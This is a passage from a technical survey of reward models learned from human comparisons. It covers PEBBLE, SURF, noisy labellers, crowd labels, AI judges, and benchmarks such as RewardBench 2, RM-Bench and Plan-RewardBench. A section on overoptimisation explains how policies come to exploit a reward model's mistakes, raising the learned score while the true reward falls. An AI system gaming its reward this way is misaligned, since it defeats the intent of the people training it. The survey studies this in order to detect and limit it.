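In control tasks, the largest reductions in the number of judgements needed came from changing the training method while keeping the same format. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the pair classifier of Christiano and colleagues but changed the training before and between questions to the human.

PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any human judgements. An untrained policy moves almost at random, and people learn little by comparing two such clips. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent therefore earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

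$$r(s) = \ln \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has already visited. The clips that people then see show more varied and coherent behaviour.

PEBBLE also stores all the agent's experience and recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, so old behaviour stays useful for training. Christiano and colleagues had chosen algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour, because the rewards kept changing. These algorithms need a great deal of new experience.

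With 1,400 simulated comparisons, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three tasks: a running cheetah, a walking two-legged robot and a walking four-legged robot. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Each result was averaged over ten runs. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards greatly improved performance, and exploration improved it further. Asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain also helped on that robot, but not on the two simpler ones.

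The researchers then judged clips themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in 2017, and a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. No experiment took more than an hour of human time. They checked the results by watching the robots. Because they were experts, their answers may have been unusually consistent.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds training data that nobody has judged. The program draws unjudged pairs of clips from the stored experience, and the reward model predicts which clip would win. If the model gives one clip a probability above 0.99, or 0.999 in some tasks, its prediction becomes a training label, called a pseudo-label. At each round of questions, the program draws ten times as many unjudged pairs as judged ones.

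SURF also cuts a shorter stretch at random from each clip and assumes that the winner stays the same. This helps because a pseudo-label seems to add little on the full clips, where the model already predicts the same winner. At a probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss is only 0.01. The model may give that winner a much lower probability on the shorter clips, so the label can still improve the model. The assumption is reasonable for steady walking, but doubtful if the cut removes the moment when a robot drops an object.

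On one robot-arm task with a few hundred simulated comparisons, SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. In Kharyal and colleagues' later tests, SURF had the higher average on only four of six tasks. If the reward model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, SURF's pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake.

### What mistakes cost

Nearly all of these experiments used a simulated labeller that never made mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021) introduced several less reliable ones. One of them chooses at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, another gives more weight to the last steps of a clip, and a third reverses the correct answer with a fixed probability. A fourth, as *RIME* (2024) describes it, calls two clips equal if their returns differ by less than

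$$\delta = \frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\,\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ the length of a run, $R_{\text{avg}}$ the policy's average return and $\epsilon$ usually 0.1. For clips of 50 steps, runs of 1,000 steps and an average return of 500, $\delta$ is 2.5. The threshold rises as the policy improves, so late in training the labeller overlooks differences that it would have reported earlier. Park and colleagues cite the benchmark for the finding that noisy answers can significantly harm learning, and set SURF's confidence threshold high for this reason.

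A simple formula shows how many extra answers random mistakes require. If a labeller reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its answers at random, the average signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$ but the variation between answers does not, as Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, points out. For closely matched pairs, $N$ such answers are therefore worth about

$$N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

error-free ones. With 10% of answers reversed, a developer needs 1.6 times as many. With 25% it is 4 times and with 40% it is 25 times.

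Mistakes on close pairs do much less damage than mistakes on clear ones, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to their effect. Yu used comparisons, without a reward model, to train a simulated spacecraft to land. With perfect answers, its average return was 262. Reversing 25% of the answers at random lowered this to 70, but the return was 258 when about the same share of answers were wrong and the mistakes were mainly on close pairs.

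Yu also tested how to allocate a limited number of comparisons among eight runs from the same starting point. Comparing all pairs at every tenth step used about 10% of the comparisons needed to do so at every step, and hardly affected the result for the spacecraft or a running robot. Comparing one random pairing of the runs at every step used 15% and reduced the running robot's final return by about a fifth. In a version with an additional learned baseline, the running robot lost about a quarter of its return even with all pairs compared at every tenth step.

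### Human comparisons from a crowd

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on real human judgements of recorded robot behaviour. For walking, running and maze tasks, 100 crowdworkers provided the judgements, with pools of about 2,000 comparisons. Ten annotators provided the judgements for robot-arm tasks.

Their reward model is a transformer with four scoring heads. For each clip, a small network sets the weight of each head's reward. They compared it with a model that scores each step separately, a similar model that filters out suspect labels, and a transformer with a single head. Each average below covers several tasks and five training runs. The arm results are success rates in percent, and the others are scores on the benchmark's own scale.

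| Tasks | Separate steps | Separate steps, filtered labels | Transformer, one head | Transformer, four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The published average for four heads on the walking and running tasks is 84.3, but the six task scores average 83.5. All the methods learned from the same judgements, so a better network can partly make up for having fewer of them. Most of the gain came from processing the clip as a whole. Adding heads helped less, and hardly at all on the arm tasks. The walking and running data come from D4RL, which Choi and colleagues considered a weak test of reward models, but the large differences here suggest that the rewards mattered.

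Yuan and colleagues then reversed a further 30% of the walking and running judgements. The four-head model kept 88% of its performance and the single-head model kept 74%. When the researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but drew them from 100 people instead of 10, the single-head model got worse and the four-head model hardly changed. They suggest that the heads learn different people's criteria. But the weights depend only on the clip, so the model gives the same answer for two people who disagree about the same pair.

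### More pairs or cleaner pairs for language models

A data set can contain far fewer comparisons than annotators made to produce it. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2 comparisons had 7,118 pairs after filtering, but annotators had judged 10,681 pairs at least three times each. That is an average of at least 4.5 graded comparisons for each pair kept, in addition to the earlier ratings.

If mistakes were purely random, judging each pair several times would be a poor use of the annotators' time. Suppose a developer can collect 30,000 judgements, and each has a 25% chance of being wrong. By the formula above, judging 30,000 pairs once each is equivalent to about 7,500 error-free comparisons. Judging 10,000 pairs three times each and taking the majority lowers the error rate to 15.6%, but is equivalent to only about 4,700 error-free comparisons.

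Cleaner data nevertheless worked better in HelpSteer2, where the best model got worse when the researchers restored the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely. This is probably because the disagreements were not random. They may have come from unclear prompts or different tastes, which more judgements would not average out. Large networks can also memorise wrong labels, which the formula does not account for.

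More data can still help a great deal if it adds something new, as when Zhang and colleagues added comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings.

### Choosing between ratings and comparisons as the answers come in

White and colleagues had suggested starting with ratings and then moving to comparisons, but did not test this. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) developed an algorithm that chooses between a rating and a comparison at every step. The goal is to find the best $k$ items in a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, on a limited budget. Ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and each format has its own cost and accuracy.

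The algorithm keeps an estimate of every item's quality $\theta_i$ and of the uncertainty about it. In the simplest version, it sets a threshold $q$ so that the expected number of items above it is $k$, then calculates the expected loss from putting items on the wrong side:

$$L = \sum_{\text{selected}} E\big[\max(q-\theta_i,\,0)\big] + \sum_{\text{others}} E\big[\max(\theta_i-q,\,0)\big].$$

The algorithm chooses the judgement that should lower $L$ most per unit of cost. If the uncertainty about an item has a standard deviation of 1, halving that standard deviation lowers the loss by about 0.20 for an item at the threshold and by about 0.08 for a selected item one unit above it. The algorithm therefore concentrates on borderline items.

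This simple version is flawed because ratings also measure the pool's overall quality, which doesn't help to choose between its members. Goldberger and Rudi corrected this by letting the threshold vary with the items' qualities. Near the end of the budget, the algorithm switches to asking for whichever judgement should most improve the selection immediately.

The algorithm was tested in simulations with 10 to 160 items and a budget of four cost units per item. A rating used one unit and was right 75% of the time. A comparison used two or three units and was right 85% of the time. In the example described in detail, the algorithm used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, spread over nearly all the items, then gradually moved to comparisons of items near the cutoff.

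Ratings alone gave 1.3 to 16 times the loss of the mixed method. When a comparison cost twice as much as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixed method. Raising the price of a comparison to three times that of a rating increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. Splitting the budget equally between ratings and comparisons did worse than the full algorithm in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%.

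In White and colleagues' study, a comparison took only 1.6 times as long as a rating. At that ratio, these simulations suggest adding ratings would bring little benefit, unless ratings were more accurate than Goldberger and Rudi assumed. Their algorithm also selects from a fixed pool, and they did not use the judgements to train a reward model, which would have to score new items.

### AI judges and tied scores

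Yu tested whether AI models also judge better by comparing, using 2,046 written descriptions of what the simulated spacecraft did from a given moment on. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked groups of them, and compared some pairs directly. Yu checked the choices these judgements implied against the true return, counting a tie as half right.

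| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Scoring and ranking covered 6,792 pairs, and direct comparison covered 823 of them. Direct comparison and ranking were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring.

Tied scores account for much of the gap. Without the ties, which each count as half right, Flash-Lite's scores are about 63% accurate and Flash's 61%. This is close to Flash-Lite's ranking accuracy but 5 points below Flash's. Flash gave almost half of the descriptions a 0 or a 9, which made it less accurate than Flash-Lite at scoring, although it was better at ranking. When it ranked the same descriptions, it left only 2.7% of pairs tied. A finer scale might have reduced the ties, but Yu did not test one.

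The true return was also an imperfect standard. The judges' assessments often differed from it on runs that reached the time limit with the spacecraft already still on the pad. The simulator gave these runs no landing bonus because the engines were still firing slightly, a condition that the judges' instructions did not mention.

Ranking also takes fewer requests. One request to rank eight descriptions orders all 28 pairs, whereas scoring them separately takes eight requests. But no format worked well on close pairs. When Yu used Flash-Lite's rankings to train a policy on a similar landing task, nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes, and Flash-Lite was right only 53% of the time on the closest of these. By the formula for random mistakes, it takes about 280 such answers to match one error-free comparison.

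## How learned reward models are tested

Some tests of a reward model need only a few judgements held out from training, while others require training a new policy from scratch. The first kind is more common, but it can mislead researchers about how useful a reward model will be.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers usually set aside some comparisons before training, then count how often the reward model scores the preferred item higher. Disagreement between people limits this accuracy. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers. If two randomly chosen annotators agree that often, even a model that always predicts the majority's choice can match at most 75.5% of individual labels.

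Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight. Suppose four answers to a prompt are, from best to worst, A, B, C and D. Three reward models put them in these orders:

| Model's order, best first | Pairs in the right order | Picks the best answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 | No |
| A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 | Yes |

If the correct ranking of four answers is A, B, C, D, a reward model that swaps C and D has the same pairwise accuracy as one that swaps A and B. Only the model that swaps C and D is reliable for best-of-N, because it still ranks A first. Another model does no better than guessing on pairs, yet it also ranks A first. For a developer who wants to discard the worst answer, the model that swaps A and B is the best of the three, because only it ranks D last.

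### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Held-out pairs differ between data sets, so results on them cannot be used to rank reward models from different developers. Lambert and colleagues released *RewardBench* (2024) to provide a common test. Some of its pairs come from existing chatbot tests, and others contain a correct program and one with a bug. The safety pairs include requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer.

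*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports about 350 pairs in the smallest of the four categories and more than 1,400 in the largest. The overall score averages the category scores, so a pair in the smallest category counts about four times as much as one in the largest. By October 2024 the best model scored 94.1, which left little room to distinguish the top models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are questions from real users that had not appeared in other tests. Outside the Ties category, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the model must score the correct one highest. The table shows the results in percent for the top model in the paper's comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge.

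| Category | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Subtle factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | They break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Wrong result | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | They mishandle a potentially harmful request | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4 | 80.5 |
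| Ties | 102 | Wrong, where several other answers are right | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties category tests the order of the scores and the sizes of the gaps between them. If the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should both score higher than "brown", and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the right ones. A model that scores red 9.0, green 4.5 and brown 1.0 has the order right, but its gap between red and green (4.5) is larger than its gap between green and brown (3.5).

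Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the right answer out of four instead of two. If a model is right on 94% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it picks the right answer out of four only $0.94^3 = 83\%$ of the time. The RMB benchmark has both formats. In *RM-OPD* (2026), four 7-billion-parameter generative reward models scored 73% to 82% on RMB's safety and code pairs, and 12 to 16 points lower when they had to find the best of several answers.

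In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reported a RewardBench 2 score of 77.4% for a 9-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way. This is below the 84.1% from 2025, but neither study tested the strongest language models of late 2026, which may do better as judges.

The same 9-billion-parameter model did much worse on part of *RM-Bench* (2024). The benchmark presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The model chose the right answer in 87.6% of pairs when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, worse than chance, when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The bias probably comes from the training data, since people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across several public data sets, a mild tendency that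 the reward model exaggerates.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet then gave some training pairs more weight and others less. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on the hardest pairs and fell to 73.6% on the easiest. These changes would have been missed by looking only at the overall RM-Bench score, which went from 66.9% to 66.4%.

### Comparing whole runs of tool-using agents

Language models increasingly act as agents, which call tools such as search engines or booking systems over many steps. An agent can write a fluent final answer that contradicts what its tools returned, so reading only that answer is not enough to judge the run. In April 2026, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues) introduced Plan-RewardBench, which contains 1,171 pairs of whole runs, with the same task and tools for both runs in a pair. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and situations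 in which the available tools don't help.

About 70% of the runs come from agents attempting the tasks naturally. The researchers made the others by introducing faults, such as ignoring a budget or repeating a failed call. Three AI judges scored each run from 1 to 5, and a further AI check had to confirm the preferred run in each pair. Two people then compared the runs in a sample of 291 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety.

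These are some of the results, in percent of pairs judged correctly:

| Model | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Safety | Average of seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General language model | 68.8 | 55.9 | 70.0 |
| Inf-ORM 70B | Single-score reward model | 65.0 | 58.5 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | General language model | 45.8 | 84.8 | 68.5 |
| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | 62.1 | 60.3 | 66.5 |

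The small differences between averages mean little. The 51 safety pairs count for a seventh of the average, but with so few pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The variation between tasks is more informative. For example, GPT-5 had the best safety score of any model tested but was no better than guessing on hard planning conversations.

Judges often preferred runs with unnecessary tool calls and gave credit for repeating a call that had already failed. A policy trained on these judgements could learn to make calls that don't help with the task. Accuracy also fell sharply for inputs above about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), where several judges did worse than chance. A judge that reads both runs together reaches that length sooner than a reward model that scores each run separately. The study did not include the leading models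 of late 2026.

### Agreement with a ranking or a known reward

In control tasks, researchers can compare a learned reward with a person's ranking of several runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this. It is Kendall's tau-b, an older statistic for comparing rankings:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

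$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In an example from their work, a self-driving car receives a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The list also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, for an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4.

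| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward's order | Success (10) | Gamble (4) | Parked (0) | Crash (−50) |
| Person's order | Success | Parked | Gamble | Crash |

Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the gamble and staying parked had the same reward, the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. Without ties, the coefficient equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it is also the same whether the best two items are swapped or the worst two.

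The coefficient reflects the sizes of gaps only when they change how the list is ranked. Crash penalties of 50 and 89 both give 0.67, while 91 gives 1, or perfect agreement. Without the gamble in the list, all three would give 1. The coefficient also depends on which runs the list contains, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend including clearly different kinds of behaviour. In their test task, a small grid game, a well-chosen list of 12 runs gave nearly the same results as a list of 1,200.

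Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for this game. They picked the one that trained the better policy 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% of the time without it. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's performance measure, which people would not have in a real task.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used real judgements from one of the researchers. Practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. The rewards from the six who saw the coefficient led to successful landings 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The researchers also turned a smooth version of the coefficient into a training loss, which did as well as or better than the cross-entropy loss on three simulated tasks. After a model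 is trained on this loss, a high coefficient on the training pairs shows only that the model fits those pairs, so an independent test needs new ones.

When the true reward is known, another measure can compare it with the learned one step by step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues introduced the EPIC distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. One such difference is potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over many steps and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

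$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Suppose a task has one state and four equally common actions, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A learned reward of 5, 7, 9 and 11 has a distance of 0, because it differs from the true reward only in scale and by a constant. A learned reward of 0, 1, 4 and 9 has a correlation of 0.958 with the true reward and a distance of 0.14. Both learned rewards would get a perfect TAC score for ranking the four actions, but the second could lead to the wrong choice when rewards add up over several steps.

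EPIC does not use human judgements, and it requires a known true reward. The distance it computes also depends on which moves are included. The standard version combines states at random, so it can include moves that no robot could make, and errors on those moves can affect the distance.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-N tests a reward model in one of its uses, without training a policy. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt. The average quality of each model's chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. *RM-Bench* reports a similar relationship for code and mathematics.

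The correlation was measured over 113 models of widely varying quality, so the benchmark may not be able to separate the best two. The correlation was also weaker for some skills, including following precise instructions. A developer with a narrow application would therefore learn more from running best-of-N on their own prompts, if they can reliably check the chosen answers.

### Training a policy

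A reward model's benchmark score is much less closely related to the result when the reward model trains a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to roughly the same result, close to the 60.3 of a version trained with DPO. The benchmark was a rough guide to which reward models would work, but only among the weak ones.

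Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different language models, even if the reward model was among the top scorers. Results were also worse when the two were trained on mismatched prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

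Frick and colleagues had earlier reported a more pessimistic result in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies. This could have happened if developers had begun tuning their models to the benchmark. Correlations are also less stable when scores fall in a narrow range.

Control tasks have the same problem, as the results of R4 and PEBBLE on the running cheetah showed.

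### Training a new policy from scratch

When a policy and a reward model learn together, the policy's success may depend on the order in which it was trained on the changing rewards. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested each finished reward model by freezing it, using it to train a new, randomly initialized policy, and measuring that policy's true return. A simulated labeller supplied the comparisons, with noise that followed the Bradley-Terry model.

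On Half Cheetah, the original policies improved with more training time during reward learning, but the new policies got worse, although the number of comparisons was the same. The experiment used ten reward-learning runs for each amount of training and five new policies for each run. With long training, nearly all the clips the labeller compared showed good running. The reward model therefore had few examples of a new policy's clumsy early behaviour and may have guided it poorly.

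A small grid with two rooms illustrates another cause. The agent earns a reward for staying in the inner room, and the original policy seldom leaves it, so the comparisons contain little about the outer room. A neural network can therefore give some states in the outer room very high scores by accident. The original policy never reaches those states, but a new one may go straight to them. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse. With the average of five models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because averaging tends to dilute accidental high scores in any one model.

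These tasks were simple, and in the grid experiments, training the original policy more did not make the problem noticeably worse. Still, the results show a weakness in experiments that report results only for the policy trained alongside the reward model, as those of Christiano and colleagues did. The R4 experiments on recorded behaviour did not have this weakness.

### Too much optimisation

A reward model can also pass all these tests and fail later, because training pushes a policy toward answers that score highly, including some that exploit the reward model's mistakes. McKinney and colleagues point to an early sign of this in Anthropic's 2022 work, where a reward model predicted human preferences less accurately among the answers it scored highest.

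Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising against a learned reward affects the true reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated a large reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on comparisons it labelled. They then optimised answers against the smaller models. The true reward rose at first, then fell, while the learned reward continued to rise.

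They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, and the change in true reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was $d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$.

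With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-N works out as follows:

| Answers drawn, $N$ | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Drawing 22,000 answers would therefore be no better than drawing six. In the experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. Benchmark accuracy does not show where the peak is, because benchmark answers do not come from a policy that has been optimized against the reward model and so tends to exploit its mistakes.

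This work predates most current training methods, but later researchers have used the same kind of test, including Zhang and colleagues in 2025 for their joint model. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues took another approach, using a reward model that produces many possible scores for each answer. The spread of the scores indicates how uncertain the model is. One way to use the spread is to subtract it from the average, so that an answer with an average of 5 and a spread of 3 loses to one with an average of 4 and a spread of 0.5. This doesn't guard against wrong scores that have a small spread. They report that subtracting the spread improved the choice of answers and, in a separate experiment, that training with their reward model led to better policies.

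### Whether a score means the same for every prompt

All the language model benchmarks described here compare answers to the same prompt. They therefore cannot test whether a score means the same from one prompt to the next, which is one of the main advantages claimed for ratings. For example, a reward model might give these scores:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 3 | 1 |
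| Second prompt | −4 | −6 |

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer above the wrong one for each of two prompts, but scores both answers to the first prompt above 0 and both answers to the second below 0. Its accuracy is 100%, but a threshold of 0 accepts the wrong answer to the first prompt and rejects the correct answer to the second. A test could instead compare every correct answer with every wrong answer, whatever the prompt, and this model would then be right in three of four comparisons. RewardBench 2 has the labels for such a test in its factuality and mathematics categories, but its official score does not use them this way. The WildReward study made a similar check using reactions from real users.

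A test of this kind would also show whether ratings provide the common scale that their supporters expect. They may not, because some training losses discard the ratings' absolute level, and people may judge answers to easy questions by a higher standard than answers to hard ones.

### The shortage of tests with people

Simulated labellers make large experiments practical, and researchers can measure success against a known true reward. But they cannot show whether people understand the question, apply the same standard for half an hour or notice the details that matter. Kharyal and colleagues report that researchers tested fewer than half of the preference-based reinforcement learning algorithms proposed from 2012 to 2024 with people other than the algorithms' authors. The figure comes from a review by Muslimani and Taylor in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement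 Learning* (2024).

The count probably makes the field's testing look better than it is, because it includes any method tested with outside participants, however few. LiRE and PEBBLE would still be excluded, because their only human judgements came from the researchers. Public benchmarks for language models reduce the need for each team to recruit people, but some of their labels come from AI judges. For factuality in RewardBench 2, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and the researchers spot-checked the results. A reward model that makes the same mistakes as the AI judges can score well on such items.
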